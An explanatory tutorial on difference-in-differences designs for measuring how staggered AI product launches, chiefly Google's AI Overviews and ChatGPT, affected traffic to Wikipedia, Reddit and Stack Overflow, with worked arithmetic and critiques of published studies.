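# Difference-in-differences designs for staggered AI product launches: estimating effects on outside platforms

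## What a difference-in-differences study of an AI launch does

Difference-in-differences (DiD) is a statistical method for estimating the effect of an event that reached one group but not another. The analyst takes the change in the group the event reached and subtracts the change over the same period in a comparison group. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular quasi-experimental research design, meaning a design that treats events no researcher arranged as something like an experiment. A standard example of such an event is the expansion of Medicaid, US public health insurance for people on low incomes, which some states adopted and others did not.

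AI product launches can be studied the same way. A company often releases a product in one country or language and adds others over the following months, so for a time some outside websites face the product and others do not. Google staggered its release of AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above the ordinary links on a search results page. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses that staggered release to estimate how many readers Wikipedia lost to AI Overviews.

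### Why outsiders need the method

The company that launches a product can measure its effect directly by withholding it from a random group of users, and it has records of what each user saw. An affected website has only its own traffic data. Its logs don't include readers who found the answer on the search results page and never clicked, and they don't show whether a fall in visits came from AI answers, a change in search ranking or a quiet month.

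Google has been quicker to dispute outside estimates than to provide its own. When the Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that people click on links less often when an AI summary appears, Google rejected the finding without publishing figures, according to Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic*. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google also disputes the traffic measure behind the newer Wikipedia estimate.

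The shortage of outside evidence has already mattered in court. In September 2025 Amit Mehta, the US judge who had ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, refused a remedy that would have let publishers withhold their pages from Google's AI features. No publisher had testified, and Mehta wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it." In *No Cure Without Evidence?*, Radsch (2026) argues that the evidence now exists, too late for that case but in time for the competition authorities in the EU, the UK, Brazil and India that are examining Google's AI search.

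Radsch is referring to a randomised experiment, the other method available to outside researchers. Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen ran it with 1,065 desktop Chrome users. When an AI Overview appeared, clicks on ordinary outbound links fell by 39.8%, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. Random assignment solves the comparison problem, but the experiment only measures what recruited people do on a results page. Website owners usually want to know how many visits they lost in total, across all users and searches, including searches that produced no AI answer. DiD estimates that total from the website's traffic.

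### The arithmetic with four numbers

Suppose a search engine adds AI answers in May in one country but not in another. A reference site has an edition in each country, and each edition gets 1,000 visits a day in April. In June, the edition in the launch country gets 900 and the other gets 950.

A simple before-and-after comparison would charge the product with 100 lost visits a day. But the edition that never met the product lost 50 as well, perhaps because students look up less in summer. Had there been no launch, the exposed edition would presumably have lost 50 too and stood at 950. It stood at 900, so the estimated effect is a loss of 50 visits a day:

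$$(900 - 1{,}000) - (950 - 1{,}000) = -50$$

That is 5.3% of the 950 visits the edition would have had without the launch. Nobody observed that figure, which economists call the counterfactual, so the credibility of a DiD study depends on how well it is justified.

With both editions starting at 1,000, the June figures alone would have given the same answer. That stops being true once the editions differ in size. If the comparison edition had gone from 1,200 to 1,150, the June figures would show a gap of 250 visits, of which 200 already existed in April. Subtracting April removes the 200 and leaves 50 again. (Unequal size does raise a new difficulty, which is whether the exposed edition would have lost 50 visits or the same 4.2% that the larger edition lost.)

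### The regression

Real studies have thousands of units and many periods, so analysts do the subtraction with a regression:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta D_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

- $Y_{it}$ is the outcome for unit $i$ in period $t$, for instance the visits to one article in one month.
- $\alpha_i$ is a constant for each unit, its *unit fixed effect*. It absorbs everything about the unit that stays the same throughout, such as the fact that one article is always more popular than another.
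- $\delta_t$ is a constant for each period, the *period fixed effect*. It absorbs whatever moves all units together, such as a summer slump.
- $D_{it}$ equals 1 if unit $i$ has the product in period $t$, and 0 otherwise.
- $\beta$ is the DiD estimate.
- $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

In the invented example both editions have $\alpha = 1{,}000$, the June effect is $\delta = -50$, and $\beta = -50$. The exposed edition's June figure is 1,000 − 50 − 50 = 900, and the equation fits all four numbers exactly. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023) note in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that with two groups and two periods the coefficient from ordinary least squares always equals the double subtraction. The regression is still useful because it also gives a standard error and extends to many units and dates.

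Fixed effects remove stable differences between units, as well as shocks that every unit shares. They don't remove a shock that hits only the treated group after the launch, so that shock biases $\beta$. For example, if the launch country holds an election after the launch and its readers visit more articles about the candidates, $\beta$ will include those extra visits and understate the number lost to the AI product.

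The coefficient estimates the *average treatment effect on the treated*, which is the average effect on the units that the product reached, in the periods when they had it. An estimate for English Wikipedia in 2024 is therefore not a forecast of the effect on German Wikipedia when the product reaches it.

### What has to be true

The step from the four numbers to a causal claim rests on three assumptions.

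The best-known assumption is *parallel trends*, which holds that without the launch, both groups would have changed in the same way. The groups can differ in size or character, so launching first in a company's largest market is not a problem as long as that market was not already on a different path. For Wikipedia, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan assume that without AI Overviews, the English and other-language editions of the same articles would have evolved similarly. No data can confirm this directly, because nobody can observe the path English Wikipedia would have taken without the launch. Analysts can check whether the groups moved together before the launch, but this evidence is only suggestive.

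The product must also have no effect before the treatment date, the date from which the analyst counts the treated group as exposed. Roth and colleagues call this assumption *no anticipation* and describe it as important and often hidden. It fails when a company tests the product on part of the public before the official launch, as Google did with AI Overviews, and the analyst counts the test weeks as part of the pre-treatment period.

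Finally, the launch must not affect the comparison group. A publisher that loses income in the launch country might cut staff who also write for the comparison edition, which could then decline because of the product too.

A little algebra shows what each failure does to the estimate. Let $\tau$ be the true effect on the treated group. Let $d$ be the difference between the two groups' changes that would have arisen without any launch, $a$ the effect that the product already had on the treated group before the treatment date, and $s$ its effect on the comparison group afterwards. Then the double subtraction gives

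$$\text{DiD} = \tau + d - a - s$$

and equals $\tau$ when the other three terms are zero. Take the estimate of −50 from the example. If the exposed edition was going to lose 30 more visits than the other edition anyway ($d = -30$), the product cost it only 20. If tests of the product had already taken 30 visits a day by April ($a = -30$), the true loss is 80. If the product also took 20 visits from the comparison edition ($s = -20$), the true loss is 70.

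When a product takes traffic away from outside platforms, early exposure and spillover onto the comparison group both make the estimated loss too small. A difference in trends can bias the estimate in either direction, which is a large part of why arguments over DiD studies tend to be about parallel trends.

### What "staggered" adds

Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, study settings in which units can adopt a treatment at different times and remain exposed to it from then on. A group with a later launch can therefore serve as a comparison for earlier groups until its own launch.

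Imagine that a product reaches English in May, Portuguese in August and German the following March. To estimate the effect on English sites in June, the analyst can use the Portuguese sites, the German sites or both. In September the Portuguese sites have the product too, and only the German ones remain. Roth and colleagues give the general rule. For a group whose launch came in period $g$, the effect in a later period $t$ is

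$$\text{ATT}(g,t) = E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid G = g] - E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid G = g'], \quad g' > t$$

Here ATT is the average treatment effect on the treated, $E$ is an average, $G$ is a group's launch period, and $Y_{g-1}$ is the outcome in the last period before the launch. The key condition, $g' > t$, limits the comparison to groups that launch after time $t$. For English in June, the formula takes the change in English traffic from April to June and subtracts the change in Portuguese traffic over the same months.

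Later-exposed groups have an advantage as a comparison over groups that the product never reaches. A company that plans to launch in two places presumably sees them as somewhat similar, whereas a place it skips may differ in ways that also affect traffic, such as stricter regulation or a strong local search engine. But once every group has the product, no comparison group is left, and neither DiD nor the alternative strategy in *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (2023) can recover effects for later periods. A fast worldwide launch may leave only a few months in which outsiders can measure effects this way, and people's habits may take longer than that to change.

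### The Wikipedia study in two versions

Wikipedia suits the method unusually well because volunteers write articles on the same subject in many languages, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, publishes traffic figures. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan could therefore compare the English article on a subject with its counterpart in a language that AI Overviews had not yet reached. In their regression, the unit $i$ is one article in one language, and $D_{it}$ equals 1 for English articles from the treatment date onward. The staggered launch provides the comparison languages, but only English switches from unexposed to exposed within the main data, so the design is the basic two-group case with many articles and many dates.

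The authors first posted the paper in February 2026, and the October version is the seventh. They changed almost every part of the design between April and October.

| | April 2026 version | October 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Page views per article per day | Visits per article per month that arrive from external search engines |
| Comparison editions | Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, pooled | German and French, each in its own regression |
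| Treatment date | 22 March 2024 | May 2024 |
| Main estimator | Linear regression in levels (raw counts) | Poisson regression, which models proportional changes |
| Sample | 52,262 articles over 292 days, 46.5 million observations | 499,927 and 530,873 matched articles, one sample for each comparison edition |
| Headline effect | About 15% fewer page views | 5.45% fewer search visits against German, 4.82% fewer against French |

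The April data run from 28 October 2023 to 14 August 2024, with 146 days on each side of the treatment date. Each observation is one article in one language on one day, and the data include about three language editions per article, counting English. The coefficient $\beta$ is −220.5, a loss of about 220 views per English article per day. The average English article in the sample had about 1,458 daily views before the treatment date, and dividing the loss by that average gives the 15%. Across all 52,262 articles, the loss is 11.5 million page views a day, or 4.2 billion a year.

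In the October version, the period after the launch runs from May to December 2024. Averaging the German and French results, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate a loss of about 100 million search visits a month, compared with actual search traffic of about 1.85 billion visits a month to the sampled English articles. They extend this to 1.2 billion visits over a full year, but only as an illustration. They do not observe which readers saw an AI Overview, so the October estimate, like the April one, measures the effect of the product's availability to English readers, not the effect of seeing an AI answer.

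Both versions find a statistically significant loss of traffic to English Wikipedia relative to the comparison editions. The headline estimate fell by about two-thirds between versions, although the product, the encyclopaedia and the two authors were the same. It had already fallen to about 5% by September 2026, when Southern reported on it. The following sections cover how each choice in the table affects an estimate, starting with the comparison group.

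## Choosing the groups to compare

A comparison group must be one that the product doesn't reach, and it must resemble the treated group closely enough to rise and fall with it. These requirements conflict because the sites most like the treated one usually have the same kind of users in the same places, and those users usually get the product at the same time. To get around this, researchers studying AI launches have looked for comparison groups in other languages, among pages that rules keep out of a product, and in countries where the company doesn't offer it.

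### Language editions in place of countries

Google launched AI Overviews country by country, but the page-view data in the April version of the Wikipedia study are split by language edition and can't be filtered by the reader's country. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan therefore used the English edition to represent the United States, and other editions to represent countries where the feature had not launched yet.

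Wikipedia's language editions only loosely match the countries where Google launched AI Overviews. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States. Many others live in countries such as the UK and India, where Google launched the feature on 15 August 2024, or in places that got it later. The German edition is a fairly clean comparison because EU countries had no AI Overviews until March 2025, after the October version's data end. The French edition is a little less clean because it has many readers in Canada and Africa, some of whom may have gained access when Google expanded the feature to more than 100 countries and territories on 28 October 2024.

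Although Spanish was the obvious choice by size, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan left it out of the April comparison group because they could not classify the edition as either exposed or unexposed. Its readers are spread across the United States, Mexico and Spain, where Google launched in May 2024, August 2024 and 2025 respectively.

The damage from a mixed readership is easy to work out. Let $p$ be the share of the treated edition's visits that come from readers who have the product, and $q$ the same share for the comparison edition. If the product removes a fraction $\theta$ of those readers' visits, the measured effect is

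$$\frac{1 - p\theta}{1 - q\theta} - 1 \approx -(p - q)\,\theta$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that exposed readers make half of English visits and a fifth of Spanish visits, and that the product removes 10% of exposed readers' visits. English traffic then falls by 5% and Spanish by 2%, so comparing the two gives an estimated loss of about 3%. Comparing English with an edition that had no exposed readers would have given the full 5%.

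Bilingual readers cause the same problem even in editions that seem entirely treated or untreated. A student in Munich who searches in English and lands on English Wikipedia counts towards the treated group, although Google had not launched the feature in Germany. That lowers $p$. A German speaker in Chicago who reads German Wikipedia raises $q$, and both kinds of reader shrink the estimate. A reader who switches from the English edition to the German one because of the product would have the opposite effect, since a visit would move from one edition to the other, but this is probably rare.

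Comparing the same article in two languages holds the subject constant but not the audience. Research reviewed in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) found that trending topics were broadly similar in the English, French and Russian editions, apart from local events and cultural matters, but that each country and edition had its own traffic trends. The October version's window includes the US presidential election of November 2024, the kind of one-sided shock described in the previous section.

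Reeves and colleagues tried to separate exposed and unexposed languages more cleanly in their own study of ChatGPT. Their unexposed group was Amharic, Farsi, Russian, Tigrinya, Uzbek and Vietnamese, whose native speakers live mostly in a country without official access. Their exposed group was English, Arabic, Italian, Swedish, Swahili and Urdu. Page views rose after ChatGPT's release, but by less in the languages where it was available. However, the cleaner split makes the two groups less alike. The Tigrinya and English editions, for example, are unlikely to have grown at the same rate without ChatGPT, because they differ so much in number of articles and in internet access where their languages are spoken. Slower growth in the exposed languages could simply reflect more mature editions.

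### One fall in English traffic, three estimates

In the October version of the Wikipedia study, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan ran the same Poisson regression against German, French and, in an appendix, Japanese. They stopped the Japanese comparison in July 2024 because Google launched AI Overviews in Japan that August. The estimated loss of search visits varied with the comparison language, from 4.82% against French and 5.45% against German to 16.53% against Japanese.

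Anyone can reproduce these figures with a calculator. With one treated edition, one comparison edition and a figure for every article in every month, the Poisson estimate reduces to a ratio of ratios:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{English after} / \text{English before}}{\text{comparison after} / \text{comparison before}} - 1$$

In the Japanese sample, the average English article went from 5,836.47 search visits a month to 4,946.87, a ratio of 0.8476. The average Japanese article went from 926.30 to 940.54, a ratio of 1.0154. Dividing one by the other gives 0.8347, a loss of 16.53%. The same arithmetic on the published averages for the other editions produces this table:

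| Comparison edition | Months after launch | Change in English | Change in comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | May–December 2024 | −15 to −16% | about −11% | −5.45% |
| French | May–December 2024 | −15 to −16% | about −12% | −4.82% |
| Japanese | May–July 2024 | −15.2% | +1.5% | −16.53% |

English traffic fell by almost the same proportion in every sample, so the comparison editions account for nearly all of the difference between the estimates. The German comparison implies that more than two-thirds of the English fall would have happened without AI Overviews, while the Japanese comparison implies that none of it would have. If Japanese search traffic had fallen by 11%, as German did, the Japanese comparison would have shown a loss of about 4.8%.

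The shorter window may explain part of the gap. American students have exams and then summer break between May and July, while the Japanese school year starts in April and runs into July. If schoolwork drives many Wikipedia searches, English traffic would have dropped relative to Japanese in those months anyway, so the 16.53% estimate is too high. German and French school calendars are closer to the American one, and the longer window averages over more of the year.

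That is a reason to prefer the smaller estimates, but it doesn't prove them right. The close agreement between the German and French comparisons is weaker support than it looks, because the two editions have neighbouring audiences and the same events can bias both. The 2024 European football championship in Germany and the Paris Olympics both fell inside the window and may have raised traffic to both editions. The study's linear test for differing trends before the launch doesn't help to choose between the three comparisons, because all of them pass it.

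The April data show an even wider spread. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan pooled four editions into one comparison group, but their published averages show that daily views per article fell by 9.6% in Portuguese, 8.8% in Japanese, 27.0% in Indonesian and 38.3% in Hindi. English views fell by 16.6%, so in proportional terms English lost 7.8% relative to Portuguese and 8.5% relative to Japanese, but gained 14% relative to Indonesian and 35% relative to Hindi. The headline regression used raw counts, which largely hide this disagreement because Hindi's 38% fall was only 45 views per article per day, compared with 242 for English.

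Using Japanese as the comparison language gives an estimate of about 8.5% in the April data and 16.5% in the October data. The two datasets cover different articles and months, and they count traffic differently. The bias from a comparison language isn't fixed, so an analyst can't measure it once and apply the same correction to other datasets.

### Pages that AI Overviews may not cite

A company's content rules can also create an unexposed group. Google's ordinary search results include adult communities on the discussion site Reddit, but the company's policies bar AI Overviews from citing them. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, use this rule to compare 70,683 ordinary communities with 34,329 adult ones.

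An advantage of this design is that both kinds of community share a site, interface and recommendation system, so a redesign or an outage affects both. The rule also applies in every country, so there is still a comparison group after a worldwide rollout.

Zhang and colleagues kept every public community with at least 10 posts in December 2023, except users' profile pages and communities that Google doesn't index. They labelled a community adult if moderators or Reddit's own system had flagged more than half of its posts that month as unsuitable for under-18s, and they never changed the label. They counted comments and distinct commenters in each community on each of the 578 days from January 2024 to July 2025, for a total of 60.7 million observations. The regression has the same form as in the previous section. The treatment date is 15 August 2024, when Google expanded AI Overviews beyond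 the United States.

Ordinary communities gained 12.6 comments a day (12.0% of their earlier average) and 6.7 commenters a day (12.4%) relative to adult ones. The effect on Wikipedia was in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is because a summary can replace an encyclopaedia entry, whereas a citation draws attention to a discussion thread that people still want to read in full. The gain had shrunk to statistical insignificance by November 2025, after Google launched AI Mode, a version of search that lets users ask the AI follow-up questions.

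Whether adult communities make a fair comparison is open to doubt. The published averages allow a first check:

| Comments per community per day | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary communities | 105.36 | 114.54 | +9.18 |
| Adult communities | 32.27 | 28.83 | −3.44 |
| Difference | | | +12.62 |

More than a quarter of the estimated gain comes from a decline in the comparison group, adult communities. Activity there fell 10.7%, from 32.27 to 28.83, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as roughly flat. If something specific to adult content caused the decline, the estimate is too high. The estimate for commenters is much less affected, because adult communities lost only 0.3 commenters a day.

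Regulation is the most obvious possible cause of the 10.7% decline. More than twenty US states passed laws requiring adult sites to check visitors' ages, and the owner of Pornhub blocked its sites in most of those states rather than comply. Zhang and colleagues point out that the laws cover only sites where more than about a third of the content is sexual, while adult posts make up roughly 5% of Reddit by one unofficial estimate. They add that people shut out of other sites may have moved to Reddit's adult communities, which would make the estimated gain too small. Their argument deals with the laws but doesn't explain the decline.

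The two groups also host different kinds of content. Zhang and colleagues had a language model sort communities by whether readers get most of the value from the posts alone, as with news or pictures, or need the discussion. It put 74% of adult communities in the posts-alone category, against 48% of ordinary ones. When the researchers compared adult and ordinary communities within each category, ordinary communities still gained 7.7 comments a day in the posts-alone category and 17.6 in the discussion-based one. So the difference in content does not by itself explain the result.

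A more serious worry is that Google may have favoured ordinary Reddit communities in ways unrelated to AI Overviews. Google signed a content licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024, and its ranking update that March greatly increased Reddit's search traffic. Zhang and colleagues looked for a jump in comments within 30 days of each event and found none. That test would not detect a slower shift in which ordinary threads kept climbing Google's rankings through 2024 and 2025, and the regression estimate would include this shift in the effect of AI Overviews.

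Finally, adult communities are also exposed to AI Overviews. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues searched Google by hand for 1,000 Reddit post titles to check that it enforced its policy of not citing adult communities. AI Overviews appeared for 285 of the 500 titles from ordinary communities and 190 of the 500 (38%) from adult ones. None cited an adult community, so the policy holds. But when an AI answer appears above the links, an adult thread can lose visits without any chance of being cited.

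The study therefore measures the advantage of being citable in a search engine that shows AI answers to both audiences. It does not measure the effect of having AI Overviews compared with having none. If AI answers caused the entire fall in adult comments, and nothing else changed, the true gain for ordinary communities was 9.2 comments a day (8.7%) rather than 12.6.

### When a product launches everywhere at once

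OpenAI released ChatGPT in most countries at once on 30 November 2022, so researchers had no group with a later launch to use as a comparison. Most early studies looked at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and used improvised comparison groups.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared it with four similar sites. Two were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese counterpart, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were mathematics forums, because the free ChatGPT of the time scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school maths exams and was little use to their members. Six months after the release, weekly posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the four sites. The average loss over the six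 months was 15%.

The Russian and Chinese sites were only partly unexposed to ChatGPT, since people there could reach it through a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues assumed that the access restrictions would at least slow adoption, but evidence from scientific writing suggests they did not slow it much. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a classifier to recognise abstracts that ChatGPT had polished and ran it on preprints, papers that scientists post before journal review. By August 2023 it flagged about 12.6% of them, and the rate was higher in countries where OpenAI barred access than elsewhere. More than 80% of the preprints from barred countries came from China, and the gap opened before any major Chinese chatbot was available to the general public.

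Scientists who write in a second language have an unusually strong reason to get around a ban, so Bao and colleagues' result may overstate use among Russian and Chinese programmers. Still, it supports del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' claim that their 25% estimate is a lower bound. For example, if Stack Overflow lost 40% of its posts and the comparison sites lost 20%, the measured gap would be only 25%, because 0.60 divided by 0.80 is 0.75.

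Local events also affect posting on comparison sites in other countries. The Chinese New Year and the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine are both visible in the posting data. If the war had a lasting effect on Russian programmers, it would bias the estimate regardless of who had access to ChatGPT.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, studied the number of questions on Stack Overflow by comparing its 50 most popular topics between October 2022 and March 2023 with the same topics a year earlier, rather than with foreign sites. ChatGPT had not been released in the winter of 2021–22, so it cannot have affected this comparison group. The design assumes that without ChatGPT, the second winter would have followed the same path as the first. Stack Overflow was already shrinking, from about 110,000 posts a week in 2016 to 60,000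 in 2022. A steady decline cancels out because it appears in both winters, but if the decline was speeding up, the extra drop would be counted as ChatGPT's effect.

To estimate ChatGPT's effect on visits to Stack Overflow, Burtch and colleagues built a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other websites whose combined traffic had tracked Stack Overflow's before the release. They chose the mix from the 1,000 most popular websites with a statistical procedure that gives most candidates a weight of zero. After the release, Stack Overflow's traffic fell about a million visitors a day below the mix's, a loss of roughly 12%. This estimate assumes that ChatGPT did not change traffic to the sites in the mix. A close match before the release doesn't establish this, and the mix could easily include a popular site that lost users to ChatGPT or gained users because of it.

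Burtch and colleagues also ran the year-on-year comparison on Reddit's programming communities and found no decline, which they took as a sign that social ties protect a community. They reported this result alongside the Stack Overflow one and did not use Reddit as a comparison group. Doing so would have required the further assumption that programmers who left Stack Overflow did not take their questions to Reddit.

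Most of these comparison groups are no longer usable. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the Chinese public in August 2023, and models became good enough at mathematics to affect mathematics forums. Later researchers have compared people's browsing with and without AI instead of comparing platforms. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Padilla and others in which adopting a chatbot cut visits to smaller websites by about 20%, and a 2026 study by Gholami and others in which adopters visited a larger number of different sites. But people choose whether to adopt AI, and that choice may coincide with other changes in their lives. Someone who starts a new job may take up ChatGPT and change their reading habits in the same week, and fixed effects won't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the job.

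The cleanest way to get an unexposed group is to create one, as Agarwal and Sen did with the browser extension that removed AI Overviews for some users. In ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, they report that over the two-week experiment, AI Overviews raised the number of searches ending without a click by 34.5% and left the total number of searches unchanged. The second finding matters for the Wikipedia study because it is evidence against an argument Google could make, that AI answers send Wikipedia extra visits by encouraging people to search more.

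### Spillovers

A spillover occurs when the product also affects the comparison group, directly or through the treated group. The estimated loss is too small if the product takes visits from the comparison group too, and too large if visits move from the treated group to the comparison group. For example, if the launch makes the treated site lose 50 visits a day and 20 of them move to the comparison site, the double subtraction gives a loss of 70, because it counts those 20 both as a fall at the treated site and as a rise at the comparison site.

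The direction of the error depends on whether the treated group gains or loses, and on what happens to the comparison group:

| Spillover | Example | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The product takes users from both groups | Russian programmers use ChatGPT through a VPN | Loss looks too small |
| Users leave the treated group for the comparison group | Programmers take their questions from Stack Overflow to Reddit | Loss looks too large |
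| The product helps the treated group and hurts the comparison group | AI answers cite ordinary Reddit communities and appear above links to adult ones | Gain looks too large |
| The product helps both groups | A newcomer who arrives through an AI citation also joins an adult community | Gain looks too small |

Spillover between adult and ordinary communities is probably small on Reddit. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 98% of the people who posted in adult communities did not post in ordinary ones. This separation also weakens the case for parallel trends, since two populations that hardly overlap have less reason to change in the same way.

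No test on the treated group's data can detect a spillover, because it affects the comparison group and starts when the treatment does. The analyst has to find out separately who uses the product, as Bao and colleagues did for scientists. Without that information, it helps to use comparison groups that are likely to bias the estimate in opposite directions. For example, a study of Stack Overflow could use both Russian sites and Reddit. The Russian comparison understates the loss if users of those sites have ChatGPT, and the Reddit comparison overstates it if Stack Overflow's users move there. The true loss would then lie between the two estimates, provided that both groups met the parallel-trends assumption.

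## Choosing the treatment date

Few AI products reach everyone on a single day, so studies of the same product can use different treatment dates. For AI Overviews, the April version of the Wikipedia study counts English readers as exposed from 22 March 2024, the October version counts them from May, and the Reddit study uses 15 August. Each date marks a real step in Google's rollout. A wrong choice puts exposed days in the "before" period or unexposed days in the "after" period, and the resulting error is simple to calculate.

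### The rollout of AI Overviews

Google first offered AI answers in search to volunteers, and it took almost two years to reach the EU.

| Date | Step | Who could see AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Opt-in experiment opens | US users who signed up |
| 30 August 2023 | Experiment reaches India and Japan | Users there who signed up |
| 22 March 2024 | Press reports a test in ordinary search | A small percentage of US search traffic, for some queries |
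| 14 May 2024 | US launch | All US users, over several days |
| Late May 2024 | Google restricts when answers appear | The same users, on fewer kinds of query |
| 15 August 2024 | Launch in the UK, India, Japan, Indonesia, Mexico and Brazil | All users there, over several weeks |
| 28 October 2024 | Expansion to more than 100 countries and territories | Users there, starting that week |
| March 2025 | Launch begins in EU countries | Users there |

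Volunteers joined the 2023 experiment through a sign-up page called Search Labs (Google, *Supercharging Search with generative AI*). Access opened on 25 May (Esmaeilzadeh and Venkatachary, *3 new ways generative AI can help you search*, 2023). *Bringing generative AI in Search to more people around the world* (Budaraju, 2023) announced the extension to India and Japan, which matters because Hindi and Japanese are comparison languages in the April version of the Wikipedia study. The experiment probably biases that comparison only slightly. Volunteers had AI answers both before and after any date in 2024, so subtracting the earlier period from the later one removes most of the effect on them.

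The March 2024 test was different because it included people who had not signed up. A Google spokesperson said it covered some queries on "a small percentage of search traffic" in the US, according to the trade site Search Engine Land's *Google starts testing AI overviews from SGE in main Google search interface*. Search Engine Land's *Google AI overviews launch in UK* reported a similar test on a small share of logged-in British users. Google's *AI Overviews in Search are coming to Canada* (2024) describes a test on a small share of Canadian searches before the launch there, and its *Introducing AI Overviews in Australia, a new generative AI experience on Search* (2024) reports that testing began a month before the Australian launch. So the official launch date in a country is usually a little later than the first exposure.

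Launches also take time. In *Generative AI in Search*, Reid (2024) announced on 14 May that the US rollout was starting and that hundreds of millions of people would have access that week. Google's *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews* describes the slower August expansion as a gradual rollout over several weeks.

The product kept changing after the launch. Users in the US soon found AI Overviews that recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza. About two weeks after the launch, Google's *AI Overviews* post reported more than a dozen technical changes, including new restrictions on which queries could trigger an answer. Reuters' *Google expands AI-generated summaries to six new countries* (2024) described this as a rollback of some capabilities. Someone who searched Google in June was therefore less likely to see an AI answer than the launch announcement suggested.

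In August Google gave links more prominence in every country that had the feature, and in early October it added links inside the text of the answers. Venkatachary (2024), in *AI Overviews in Search are coming to more places around the world*, reported that these changes sent more traffic to the cited sites than earlier designs had. Venkatachary's list of supported languages included English, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish, but not German or French. A Canadian who searched in French in November 2024 probably saw no AI Overview in French, so French Wikipedia may be a cleaner comparison than its Canadian readership suggests.

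### The cost of a wrong date

Give each day a number for the product's effect on that day's traffic, with zero for days before anyone had the product. If parallel trends holds, the difference-in-differences estimate is the average of these numbers over the "after" period minus their average over the "before" period:

$$\text{DiD} = \bar{\tau}_{\text{after}} - \bar{\tau}_{\text{before}}$$

Now suppose that the effect has the same size, $\tau$, on every exposed day. Each average is then $\tau$ multiplied by the share of days in that period with exposure, which gives

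$$\text{DiD} = \tau\,(\lambda_{\text{after}} - \lambda_{\text{before}})$$

where $\lambda$ is the exposed share. With the right date, $\lambda_{\text{after}}$ is 1, $\lambda_{\text{before}}$ is 0, and the estimate equals $\tau$. A date that is too early puts unexposed days into the "after" period and lowers the first share. A date that is too late puts exposed days into the "before" period and raises the second. Both mistakes shrink the estimate towards zero.

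Misplaced days shrink the estimated effect in proportion to their share of the period they are wrongly assigned to. Thirty unexposed days in an "after" period of 100 days reduce the estimate by 30%, while thirty exposed days in a "before" period of 300 reduce it by only 10%. So when the date is uncertain and there is far more data from before the launch than after it, choosing the later candidate date shrinks the estimate less.

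The October version of the Wikipedia study has a small error of this kind because its data are monthly. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan count all of May 2024 as exposed, but if exposure began on 15 May, it covered only 17 of the month's 31 days. The "after" period runs from May to December, so the exposed share is (17/31 + 7)/8, or 94%. Correcting for this would raise the estimated loss relative to German from 5.45% to about 5.8%. The error is larger in the Japanese comparison, where the "after" period is only three months and the exposed share is 85%. Its estimate of 16.53% would become about 19.5%.

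The April version counts 146 days as exposed, starting on 22 March. If the March test was too small to matter and the effect began with the full launch on 15 May, only 92 of those days were actually exposed, and the estimate would be 92/146, or 63%, of the true effect.

The treatment date in the Reddit study is late. The "before" period runs for 227 days, from 1 January to 14 August 2024, and US users had AI Overviews for the last 93 of them (41%). If the entire effect came from US users and started in full on 14 May, an estimate using the August date would capture only 59% of it. Reddit has many users outside the US, so the expected loss is less than 41%.

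Zhang and colleagues checked their choice by estimating the effect again with 14 May as the treatment date. The gain for ordinary communities fell from 12.62 comments a day to 10.68. Those two numbers are enough to work out how the gain was split between the period when only the US had the feature and the period after the expansion. Let $x$ be the average gain from 14 May to 14 August, and $y$ the average gain over the 351 days after that, both measured against the months before the US launch. Then

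$$\frac{93x + 351y}{444} = 10.68 \qquad\text{and}\qquad y - \frac{93}{227}\,x = 12.62$$

The solution is $x \approx 1.3$ and $y \approx 13.2$. Early US exposure therefore changed the main estimate only slightly, since it would have been 13.2 instead of 12.6 with a clean "before" period.

The low value of $x$ is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger August estimate to the international rollout, but the US is Reddit's biggest market, and the gain after the August expansion was ten times the gain when only the US had the feature. Perhaps Google's restrictions in late May kept AI answers rare over the summer, or people took months to respond, or the more prominent links of August and October sent more people to Reddit. The August estimate could also reflect a cause unrelated to AI Overviews.

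### Dropping the test weeks

When nobody knows how far a product had spread during some weeks, the analyst can leave those weeks out. The "before" period then ends before the first public test, the "after" period starts at the full launch, and the exposed share is again 0 before and 1 after.

In an appendix to the April version, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan removed the test weeks, and the estimated loss per English article grew from 220.5 to 243.7 views a day. The formula predicts an increase, but a much larger one. If the main estimate had captured only 63% of the effect, removing the test weeks should have raised it to about 350.

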